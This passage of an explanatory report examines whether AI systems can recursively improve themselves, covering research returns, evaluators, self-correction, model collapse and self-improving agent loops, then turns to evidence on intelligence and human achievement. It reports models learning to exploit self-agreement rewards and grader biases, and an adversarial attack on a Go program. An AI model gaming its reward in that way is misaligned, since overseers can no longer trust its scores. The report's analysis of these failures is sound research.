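They conclude that the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet. The threshold is less certain than the calculation suggests, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows the threshold for different rates, with the other numbers kept the same.

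| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than the assumed threefold rate. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If progress hasn't sped up to match, the returns to research are lower than in the table and the threshold is higher.

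The 9% is also an average, so the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. If the first ten of the 16 points each added 5%, the last six must have added about 16% each to reach fourfold in total, which would put them above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has probably been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They also warn that passing the threshold might cause only a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part free, the total cost falls by only half. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

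AI agents may be especially likely to cause such spurts if they mostly find the easy improvements, as *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests. The paper compares an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but reaches only the low ones. METR looked for evidence in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. Much of that time went into ideas that failed.

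METR then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, each with a budget of up to $10,000. At the estimated cost of human work, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and later improvements may have cost people more than earlier ones, so the comparison may be unfair to the models. Still, the models had difficulty finding further gains on a task with a clear score, where one would expect AI to do well.

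Even if AI gets much better at this kind of optimisation and training algorithms improve rapidly, the resulting models might not get much better at other work, perhaps because that work needs data the laboratory doesn't have. AI would then be recursively improving its ability to do AI research, but its general intelligence might lag far behind.

### If AI did all the research

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the returns to research, partly because they consider what happens after full automation. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of researchers. Their central estimates of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and no bottleneck emerged, AI progress would become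 ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The calculation uses an average $\lambda$ of 1.40 and an average $\beta$ of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last, and the first takes 4.5 months. But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much, whereas Jones's model allows at most twice as much. If we keep the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ the same, a tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years when $\lambda$ is 1 and about three years when it is 0.6. The result still looks like an explosion, but the ratio alone doesn't determine its speed.

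The ratio is uncertain too. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The interval for the third area, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues explain why the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on it. If so, the true ratio would be lower with computing power held fixed. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers by counting people who published papers in each area. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful, which could make the estimates too high or too low depending on how fast those fields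 grew.

These are decent reasons to take a software explosion seriously, but they don't independently confirm Cunningham and colleagues' model or Whitfill and Wu's. Whitfill co-wrote all three sets of estimates, and all three rely on much of the same scarce data about a few companies. Chan and colleagues accept that the ratio must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits, and say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

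The prospects are better if computing power can grow too. More capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips for training and experiments, so this wider loop might sustain itself even if software alone can't. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold each year since 2010. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories still rely largely on investors for funding, and that spending can't outgrow the economy forever. The wider loop is also slower, because chips take a long time to produce.

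## Whether a system can improve on its own judgement alone

However cheap AI research becomes, self-improvement requires a way to tell which changes are improvements. Schaul (2024) points out in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that feedback gives learning its direction, and that without it a system only modifies itself rather than improving. The evaluator that provides this feedback could be a test suite, a person or the system itself.

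An evaluator's mistakes can outweigh its successes. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to itself, of which 100 would help and 900 would each do as much harm as a good change does good. An evaluator that accepts 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones lets through 90 good changes and 180 bad ones, so the system gets worse. If it instead accepts only 1% of the bad changes, it lets through just 9 of them, and the system improves. But good changes may become rarer as the easy ones run out. If only 10 in 1,000 would help, this stricter evaluator accepts 9 good changes and about 10 bad ones. A loop can therefore improve the system at first and later make it worse, even if the evaluator's accuracy stays the same.

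### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far one can trust them. The most reliable ones cover the fewest tasks.

| Evaluator | What it can judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Formal proofs | It never accepts an invalid proof, but can't tell whether a theorem matters |
| Test suite, compiler or benchmark | Programs and other work that a computer can run or score | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
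| Another model that grades the work | Almost any text | The system can learn to exploit the grader's biases |
| The model's own confidence, or how often it repeats an answer | Anything the model can answer | The model may be confidently wrong |

Language models that grade answers agree with people about 80% of the time, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite, but they tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. The ranking of evaluators has no separate row for physical experiments. These can test claims that no proof checker can, but they are slow, costly and noisy. Chen and colleagues noticed across the papers that systems have improved most where the evaluator is near the top of the ranking, but they did not measure this.

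They also distinguish two kinds of improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the evaluator. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

"Bounded refinement" is a slightly misleading name, because a fixed evaluator doesn't always limit how much a system can improve. Chen and colleagues describe it as convergent, which is true when the evaluator is a benchmark with a top score of 100%. But a system can prove harder and harder theorems with the same proof checker, and there are infinitely many to prove.

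### Asking a model to correct itself

In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could find and fix their own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking a model a question, asking it to review its answer, and then asking the question again with the review attached. The model had up to two rounds of correction. In one version, the software checked each answer against the correct one and let the model try again only if its answer was wrong. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

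| Model and task | First answer | Corrected, with answers checked | Corrected, on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the checks, every score fell. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

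Even the gains with checking are little evidence of the models' ability to correct themselves. The common-sense questions have five options each, so someone who guessed at random among the untried options would fix half the mistakes in two attempts. That would raise GPT-3.5's score to about 88%, close to what it achieved with checking, and GPT-4's to 91%, higher than it achieved.

Huang and colleagues also had three copies of a model debate the mathematics problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses in total, the copies scored 83.0%. A single answer scored 76.7%, and taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. So a model can do better without outside feedback, because its correct answers match one another more often than its mistakes do. But the benefit is limited, because once there are enough answers to show which one the model gives most often, adding more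 doesn't change the result.

These models are old, and later ones are better at noticing errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model sometimes recovered, but in one version of the test the planted mistakes lowered success rates by an average of about 62 percentage points. That average excludes DeepSeek's R1, the only model whose performance didn't drop meaningfully. DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. An external signal during training can evidently give a model better judgement, which it can use after the signal is gone.

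This makes "cannot self-correct" too strong a claim about current models, but it doesn't show that self-correction can go on for long. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that when models revise their own text, the gains usually stop within a few rounds. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times. The revisions contained less and less new material, with a fall of 55% over the ten rounds. This was probably because the models had got stuck, not because the work was already good, since they started making progress again when the researchers added a single outside check in the third round.

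### Training on one's own output

A model's revisions disappear when the conversation ends, unless someone trains a new model on them. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model learned from text the previous one wrote, rare kinds of text disappeared first and the output eventually became repetitive nonsense. They called this model collapse. When they kept a tenth of the original human data in the training data, a small language model got only slightly worse.

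A simplified case shows why rare facts disappear first. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and each generation trains on a million documents from the one before. A fact that appears in one document per million has a 37% chance of being missing from the next sample, and if it is, no later generation can recover it. Common material lasts far longer. The chance that two randomly chosen documents differ would take about 693,000 generations to halve. A loop of 73 generations, as in Chalmers's thousandfold improvement, would hardly affect this measure of diversity but could lose many rare facts.

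Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turned this into a general argument against recursive self-improvement. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of fresh outside data in round $t$, and let $e_t$ be the gap between some average in the model's output and the true value. Then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)e_t + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the random error from training on a limited sample. Fresh data pulls the model back towards the truth. If the random errors stay the same size and 10% of the data is fresh, the typical gap settles at about 2.3 times the error from a single round. With 1% fresh data it settles at about 7 times. With none, it reaches 10 times after 100 rounds and keeps growing. Zenil first argued that a self-improving system must eventually rely almost entirely on its own output, so $\alpha_t$ would approach zero and the model would inevitably degenerate.

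The conclusion depends on the random errors staying the same size. If each round uses twice as much data as the last, the variance of the error halves every time, and the typical gap never exceeds about 1.4 times the first round's error, even with no fresh data. Fresh data may also be a small share of the total but still a large amount. If a laboratory collects a million new documents every round while its synthetic data doubles, the fresh share approaches zero, but the laboratory still learns more about the world each round. In a revised version, Zenil accepts that a vanishing share of outside data needn't cause collapse.

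A more important assumption is that the model trains on whatever it produces. Suppose it solves a certain kind of programming problem 5% of the time. If it trains on 100 of its own attempts, about 95 will be wrong and it will still solve about 5%. If a test suite removes the wrong attempts first, the model learns only from the five or so that worked and should succeed more often. The early version of Zenil's argument makes an exception for cases like this, where a formal system that a computer can run determines what is true. The revised version treats self-play, proof checkers and tests as sources of information from outside the model, so it doesn't count loops that use them as closed.

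Zenil also argued at first that a closed loop can't become more intelligent, because processing data can't add information about the world. As with Mahoney's bound, the mistake is to equate information with skill. Two systems with the same evidence may differ greatly in what they can work out from it. Zenil corrects the mistake in the revised version, calling the information bound "the floor of the discussion, not its conclusion". He recommends searching for short programs that could have generated the data, since such a program predicts things nobody has yet observed. But a short program can be wrong, so a system that uses this method still has to test its predictions against something independent.

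The argument still counts strongly against a loop that learns from everything it produces, or one in which the model is its own filter. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes research in which a model earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own answers. Both its answers and its rewards improved at first. With longer training, the model learned to exploit the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed. A model can earn this reward every time by giving the same answer to every question, whether or not the answer is correct.

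An external signal doesn't guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model earned rewards for code that passed its tests, yet its success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero. Some external signal is necessary for long-run improvement on most tasks, but nobody has established how much is enough.

### What a closed system would need

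Schaul is more optimistic about closed systems. He imagines an agent inside a system that gets no information from the world, and an observer outside who measures its performance but can't tell it the result. He argues that the agent could master any ability the observer cares about if it met three conditions:

- Feedback: the signal inside the system must contain enough information and keep matching what the observer wants.
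- Coverage: the agent must keep generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent must have enough computing power and memory.

His example is an agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The system contains a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a point for each new valid proof of a statement in the collection, and it can invent lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones). Over time it may learn which lemmas are most useful, prove more of the collection, and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis.

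Schaul and Zenil define the system differently, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. Schaul includes the proof checker in the system, whereas Zenil counts it as an outside source because it doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. They agree that the agent needs a check it can't corrupt. Schaul's claim about "any" ability is still too broad, because an isolated agent can't learn new facts about the world.

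Board games such as Go meet the feedback condition because the rules determine who won. Self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, also keeps the result informative, because the opponent improves as fast as the player. The result of an evenly matched game provides one bit of information, compared with an average of about 0.08 bits when the player has a 1% chance of winning, so a beginner who played only champions would learn very little from the results.

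Even with perfect feedback, a system can keep weaknesses that its training rarely exposes. KataGo, a program that learned Go mainly through self-play, was stronger than any human professional. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games by leading it into unusual positions that it misjudged. A human amateur then learned the same strategy. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but few that would have exposed this weakness.

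Programming can work in a similar way. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents small programming tasks and then learns by solving them. In some tasks, it must predict a program's output from a given input. In others, it must find an input that produces a given output, or write the program itself. The computer runs each program to check that the task is valid and to get the answer, so the model can create tasks without having to be right about them. But the model has already learned from human text, so the "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to the later training.

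Language in general is harder. Schaul thinks that no current method of training language models gives a closed system good enough feedback. Predicting the next word is a well-defined task, but it doesn't measure usefulness. People can judge usefulness, but then the system isn't closed, and a model trained to imitate their judgements can be exploited. He proposes that agents play many different "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A critic would then judge which games are worth playing. That may be easier than judging every sentence, but the system still depends on the critic's judgement. Schaul doesn't test this proposal.

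### Loops that have improved AI systems

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change helps. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an earlier agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

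After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, up from 20% at the start. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but on the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to only 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both versions, so some of the best agent's 38% was probably luck. Choosing the highest scorer out of many agents tends to select one that was lucky on those tasks.

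The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its descendants, made all the changes. This version did worse, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. That is modest evidence for what Yampolskiy calls strong self-improvement. Keeping weaker agents in the archive also helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a loop that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them.

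But the agents could change only the software around the language model, for example by adding a more precise editing tool or programming themselves to make several attempts at a task. They couldn't change the model itself or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs in a similar way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs, uses language models to propose changes, and scores the results automatically. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one routine used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so this is a case of AI speeding up the development of its own successors.

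The loop is weak, however. The two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Chen and colleagues also mention better data-centre scheduling and simpler circuit designs. AlphaEvolve can keep finding gains of this kind as long as there are other parts to improve, but the gain from each part is limited.

People also choose the target. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer must first provide instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. Preparing these can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For instance, if someone asks for the tightest way to pack circles into a square but forgets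 to forbid overlaps, the best-scoring program will put all the circles on top of one another.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) automated a larger part of AI development. Its agents handled post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, for a model with 30 billion parameters. The model had to solve logic puzzles for a public competition. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different changes to the training data and methods, while an eighth left them unchanged for comparison. Another agent then used the results to decide what to try next. The loop ran for several weeks without human help. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), by contrast, an agent diagnoses problems and proposes changes, but a person approves each training run.

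| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system's final score ranked eighth out of about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry's 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record by improving the model's results on equation puzzles, where it had looked weakest, but the leaderboard score barely moved. In their next plan, the agents therefore treated high internal scores as suspect and looked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score.

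Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about which evidence to trust, and Chen and colleagues call it the first sign outside theory that a loop might avoid being misled by its own evaluator. It is impressive, but the agents didn't do it on their own judgement. They used the leaderboard, a reliable external signal, to correct a less reliable internal one. Their instructions, which they couldn't change, told them to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best result and round 4 like a step backwards.

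Shi and colleagues report only one such run. The agents also saw the leaderboard after every round, so part of the gain may be specific to that test, though human competitors could see it too. The improved model was not added to the agents doing the research. Every round started from the same human-checked code, and only the plan and a record of findings carried over. An earlier design, in which agents built on one another's unfinished work, had failed because unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes.

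### How long the gains last

All these loops show that improvement is possible, but they differ in how long it continued and what would eventually stop it.

| Loop | How long it improved | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A model revising its own answers | A few rounds, if at all | It runs out of new information |
| A model rewarded for agreeing with itself | For a while, before collapsing | It learns to exploit the reward |
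| AlphaGo Zero | About 40 days in its longest run | Perfect play |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds | The unchanging language model, or a perfect test score |
| AlphaEvolve in Gemini's training | DeepMind reported a 1% saving, not a series of gains | Each routine's share of the total cost |
| A-Evolve-Training | Four rounds, with smaller gains in the last two | A perfect leaderboard score, or overfitting to the leaderboard |

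The three loops that worked on AI systems were too short to show whether their gains would have continued. Running them for longer wouldn't settle this either, because their benchmarks have a maximum score, and a system that reached it would need harder tests to guide any further improvement.

A system could write those tests itself, but it might repeat its own mistakes in them. A model that has wrongly learned that 1900 was a leap year may write a calendar program with that error and a test that the program passes. Chen and colleagues describe several attempts to get round this, including the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. They think it is still unclear whether such systems escape the circularity or just move it elsewhere. Moving it seems more likely if the evaluators learn only from the agents. New tests based on experiments or users' complaints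 would be more independent, but the system could then improve no faster than experiments and users supplied them.

Mathematics and some kinds of programming avoid this problem, because a system can make the tasks harder while the proof checker or the computer stays the same. These are the fields where a system could most plausibly keep improving for a very long time without outside help. Whether that would make the system more intelligent in general depends on how much of the skill carries over to work that is harder to check. The features that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered also helped with other models and programming languages, but all of those tests involved writing code.

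## Whether measured intelligence predicts what people achieve

A system that kept getting better at mathematics and programming would earn higher and higher test scores but might not achieve much more in the world. Researchers have a century of evidence on how closely test scores and achievement go together in people, because they can test someone's intelligence in youth and look decades later at their job, income or inventions.

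Most of these studies report a correlation, which is 0 if people with higher scores do no better on average and 1 if scores predict the outcome perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that scores account for. Scores account for 25% of the variation when the correlation is 0.5, but only 9% when it is 0.3.

### Job performance

For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered it to 0.31. The estimated share of variation in job performance that intelligence accounts for therefore fell from 26% to about 10%. The two figures draw on much of the same evidence, and the dispute is mainly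 about a statistical correction.

The US Employment Service ran over 700 studies in which workers took an aptitude test and supervisors rated their work. In the studies of moderately complex jobs that Schmidt and Hunter relied on, the average correlation was only 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which lowers the measured correlation. Correcting for this raises the figure to 0.36, and few people in the field object to the correction.

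The disputed correction is for range restriction. Suppose the correlation among all applicants for a job would be 0.50, but the employer hires only the half with the best test scores. The employees' scores vary only 60% as much as the applicants' scores, and the correlation among the employees is about 0.33. A researcher who studied only these employees would underestimate how useful the test was for choosing between applicants, so it makes sense to adjust the figure upwards.

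Hunter didn't know how much applicants' scores varied for each job, so he pooled employees from many jobs and estimated that applicants' scores varied 1.5 times as much as those of the people hired. This raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51. But Sackett and his colleagues point out that the employers in these studies had hired people by means other than the test, such as interviews. No common hiring method seems to correlate with intelligence above about 0.5, so hiring that way barely narrows the range of test scores, and the right correction is usually under 10%. For Hunter's 1.5 to be correct, employers would have needed a method that correlated with the test at 0.80 or more.

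Sackett and his colleagues admit that they had used and taught the same faulty corrections. Their estimate of 0.31 also includes European studies and jobs of every level of complexity, and they did not correct it for range restriction. They accept that some restriction is likely, but under the most extreme conditions they consider plausible, correcting for it would raise the estimate only to about 0.35.

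Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the case for leaving such studies uncorrected. Other critics object to pooling simple and complex jobs, since ability predicts performance better in complex ones. That objection is fair for work like scientific research, for which 0.31 may be too low. For jobs in general, Sackett's argument looks strong, because nobody has identified a hiring method that would justify Hunter's correction. "Performance" in these studies mostly means a supervisor's opinion.

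### Education, income and wealth

A 2007 meta-analysis by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined studies that tested people's intelligence and later recorded their success. Intelligence correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. It predicted success well, but not overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' social position did.

The correlations get weaker as the outcomes get further from the classroom. Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, argues that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through education, and that it makes little difference among people with the same amount of schooling. Intelligence still has a real effect, since it helps people get through school, but part of its value then comes from how a society hands out qualifications and jobs.

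Zagorsky (2007), in *The impact of IQ on wealth, income and financial distress*, studied 7,403 Americans whom a government survey had followed since 1979. Each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after controlling for various other factors. A difference of 15 points, or one standard deviation, would therefore correspond to roughly $3,500 to $9,200 a year. Yet he found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth (what people own minus what they owe). He told The Washington Times (2007) that even among people with IQs above 125, 6% had reached the limit on their credit cards and 11% missed payments.

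*Understanding the functional form of the relationship*, a 2023 study of childhood ability and adult finances, found that more able people saved more, but the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for income. Controlling for income can remove part of the effect being measured, because intelligence may make people richer by raising their income. The result therefore doesn't establish that intelligence helps people earn money but not keep it, although that conclusion would fit the earlier evidence that clever people are prone to some reasoning biases.

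### Whether ability stops helping at the top

These correlations summarise the whole range of ability, and most people are near the middle. For recursive self-improvement, it matters more whether extra ability keeps helping people who already have a lot of it.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) suggests that measured intelligence might not always predict what people achieve. The study compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men, who took a cognitive test for military service at 18 or 19, with their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Men who earned more generally had higher scores. But above about €60,000 a year, average scores levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

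Other studies find no point at which higher scores stop being useful. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for one among 48,558 people from four representative studies in the United States and Britain, and found none. For most outcomes in work, education, health and social life, a straight line described the effect of ability about as well as a curve. Allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1% of the variation on average.

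This is weaker evidence about the very top of the ability range than it seems, because a representative sample of that size would include only about 65 people more than three standard deviations above average. If ability stopped helping at that level, the fit of the line would hardly change.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) was designed to fill this gap. Since 1971 it has followed over 5,000 talented people, most of whom took the SAT, a university entrance test, at about the age of 12. Many of them would have got nearly full marks on a test meant for their own age group, whereas the SAT could distinguish between them. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) describe a comparison of over 2,300 participants in the top 1% of ability. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or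 an income in the top 5%.

In one analysis of the study, 13.2% of the top quarter held patents, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and about 1% of all Americans. Similarly, 10.5% of the top quarter had incomes in the top 5%, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. So differences in ability at age 12 still mattered among people who were all exceptionally able, but nearly nine in ten of the most able group did not reach the top 5% of incomes. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010), which also uses SMPY data, rejects the idea that more ability stops mattering above some threshold, but adds that people's interests and the lives they want also affect their careers.

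The table shows how the designs differ. It includes a Finnish and Norwegian study that repeated the Swedish analysis.

| Study | People | What it compares | Result at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuschnigg and colleagues | 59,000 men in Sweden | Average ability at each level of earnings | Ability levels off |
| Bratsberg and colleagues | Over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway | Average ability at each level of earnings, and the reverse | Both relationships get steeper |
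| Brown and colleagues | 48,558 people in the US and Britain | Average outcomes at each level of ability | Ability keeps helping |
| Lubinski and Benbow | Over 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability | Rare achievements at each level of ability | Ability keeps helping |

Keuschnigg and colleagues report how able successful people are, while the Brown and SMPY results show how successful able people become. These questions can have different answers even in the same population. Suppose there are 100,000 moderately able people, of whom 10% get good jobs and 1% make a fortune, and 1,000 exceptional people, of whom 60% get good jobs and 5% make a fortune. Exceptional ability makes a good job six times as likely and a fortune five times as likely. Because there are so few exceptional people, they make up only 5.7% of those with good jobs and 4.8% of those with fortunes. A study of only the successful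 people would therefore find slightly lower average ability among those with fortunes than among those with good jobs, even though exceptional ability made both outcomes more likely.

In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu used a more general model to show how this can happen. In one version, described in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, each success makes the next one more likely. A lucky start can't help the most skilled people much, because they already succeed nearly every time, but it does help the far more numerous people of moderate skill, some of whom end up with the most extreme success.

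So the Swedish result doesn't contradict Brown or SMPY, but it may not be true of top earners in general. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) found in *Steeper at the Top* that in Finland and Norway, average ability rises fastest with earnings among the highest earners. The top 1% scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores.

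The reason for the difference is unclear. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft, shows that the Finnish and Swedish results are very similar except among the top tenth of earners. The Swedish test sorts everyone into only nine groups, so it separates very able men poorly, but the Finnish results had the same shape when Terviö used nine groups instead of more precise scores. He wondered whether business owners in the two countries might report their income differently, or whether some future high earners in Sweden hadn't tried very hard on the test. He couldn't think of an economic reason for ability to matter less at the top in Sweden. Two countries show a steeper relationship and only one shows a plateau, so we shouldn't assume that ability usually stops distinguishing top earners.

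Terviö also cites a Finnish study of inventors, whose work is closer to what self-improvement requires. About 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

People often disagree about whether a correlation of about 0.3, which is close to Sackett's estimate for ability and job performance, is large or small. If ability and an outcome both follow normal distributions with this correlation, ability explains 9% of the variation in the outcome. The other 91% comes from everything else, including personality, family and luck.

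Take someone three standard deviations above average in ability, with an IQ of 145. Her expected outcome is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ standard deviations above average, which is better than about 82% of people. To be in the top 1%, she has to be 2.33 standard deviations above average. Outcomes for people of her ability have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.3^2} \approx 0.95$, so her chance is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33 - 0.9}{0.95}\right) \approx 7\%,$$

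where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The chance for people in general is 1%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of ability and other correlations.

| IQ | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 115 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 130 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 145 | 3.9% | 6.7% | 17% |

If intelligence and achievement have a correlation of 0.3, a person with an IQ of 145 is about nine times as likely to reach the top 1% of achievement as someone of average intelligence, but still has only about a 7% chance of doing so. People who accept this correlation can therefore disagree about how much intelligence matters, depending on which of the two figures they emphasize.

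In the same example, the most successful 1% would have an average IQ of about 112, and only about one in a hundred of them would have an IQ above 145. So the modest average ability of top earners in Sweden isn't surprising, although this simple model doesn't predict that it would level off. Most people with very high IQs would have ordinary careers even if ability helped them a great deal, so it also isn't surprising that they don't run the world, a fact Chollet took as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

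Real outcomes such as income and patents don't follow a normal distribution, and measured intelligence may not predict them equally well at every level. But it can explain a small share of the variation and still go with a large change in the odds, and that doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Individuals and whole countries

Comparing people within one country may miss some of the effects of intelligence, because one person's ability can also benefit others. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average test score matters far more for its people's prosperity than their own scores do. In the estimates behind his argument, one extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for an individual but about 6% higher output per person for a country.

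Jones proposes several ways in which people's ability could benefit others. More able groups may save more, cooperate better and choose better policies. He also draws on Michael Kremer's theory of production, in which one worker's mistake can ruin everyone's work. Suppose ten workers each do one step in making a product, and each gets it right 95% of the time. About 60% of the products will work. If one worker improves to 99%, the share that work rises to only 62%, but if all ten do, it rises to 90%.

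The difference between 1% and 6% is better evidence for Jones than a difference in correlation, because averaging doesn't make each point worth more. If ability helped only the person who had it, a country that scored one point higher should be about 1% richer. A higher correlation between countries than between people wouldn't be enough to support Jones, because individual luck mostly cancels out in a national average, so averages tend to correlate more closely even if nobody benefits from anyone else's ability.

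But the difference could also arise because wealth raises test scores by providing better schools, food and health care. Average scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to explain, so living conditions can affect them. Critics have also attacked the data used in much of the research on national IQs, a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen whose figures for many poor countries came from small or unrepresentative samples. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues reviewed the evidence for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and put the average IQ at about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70.

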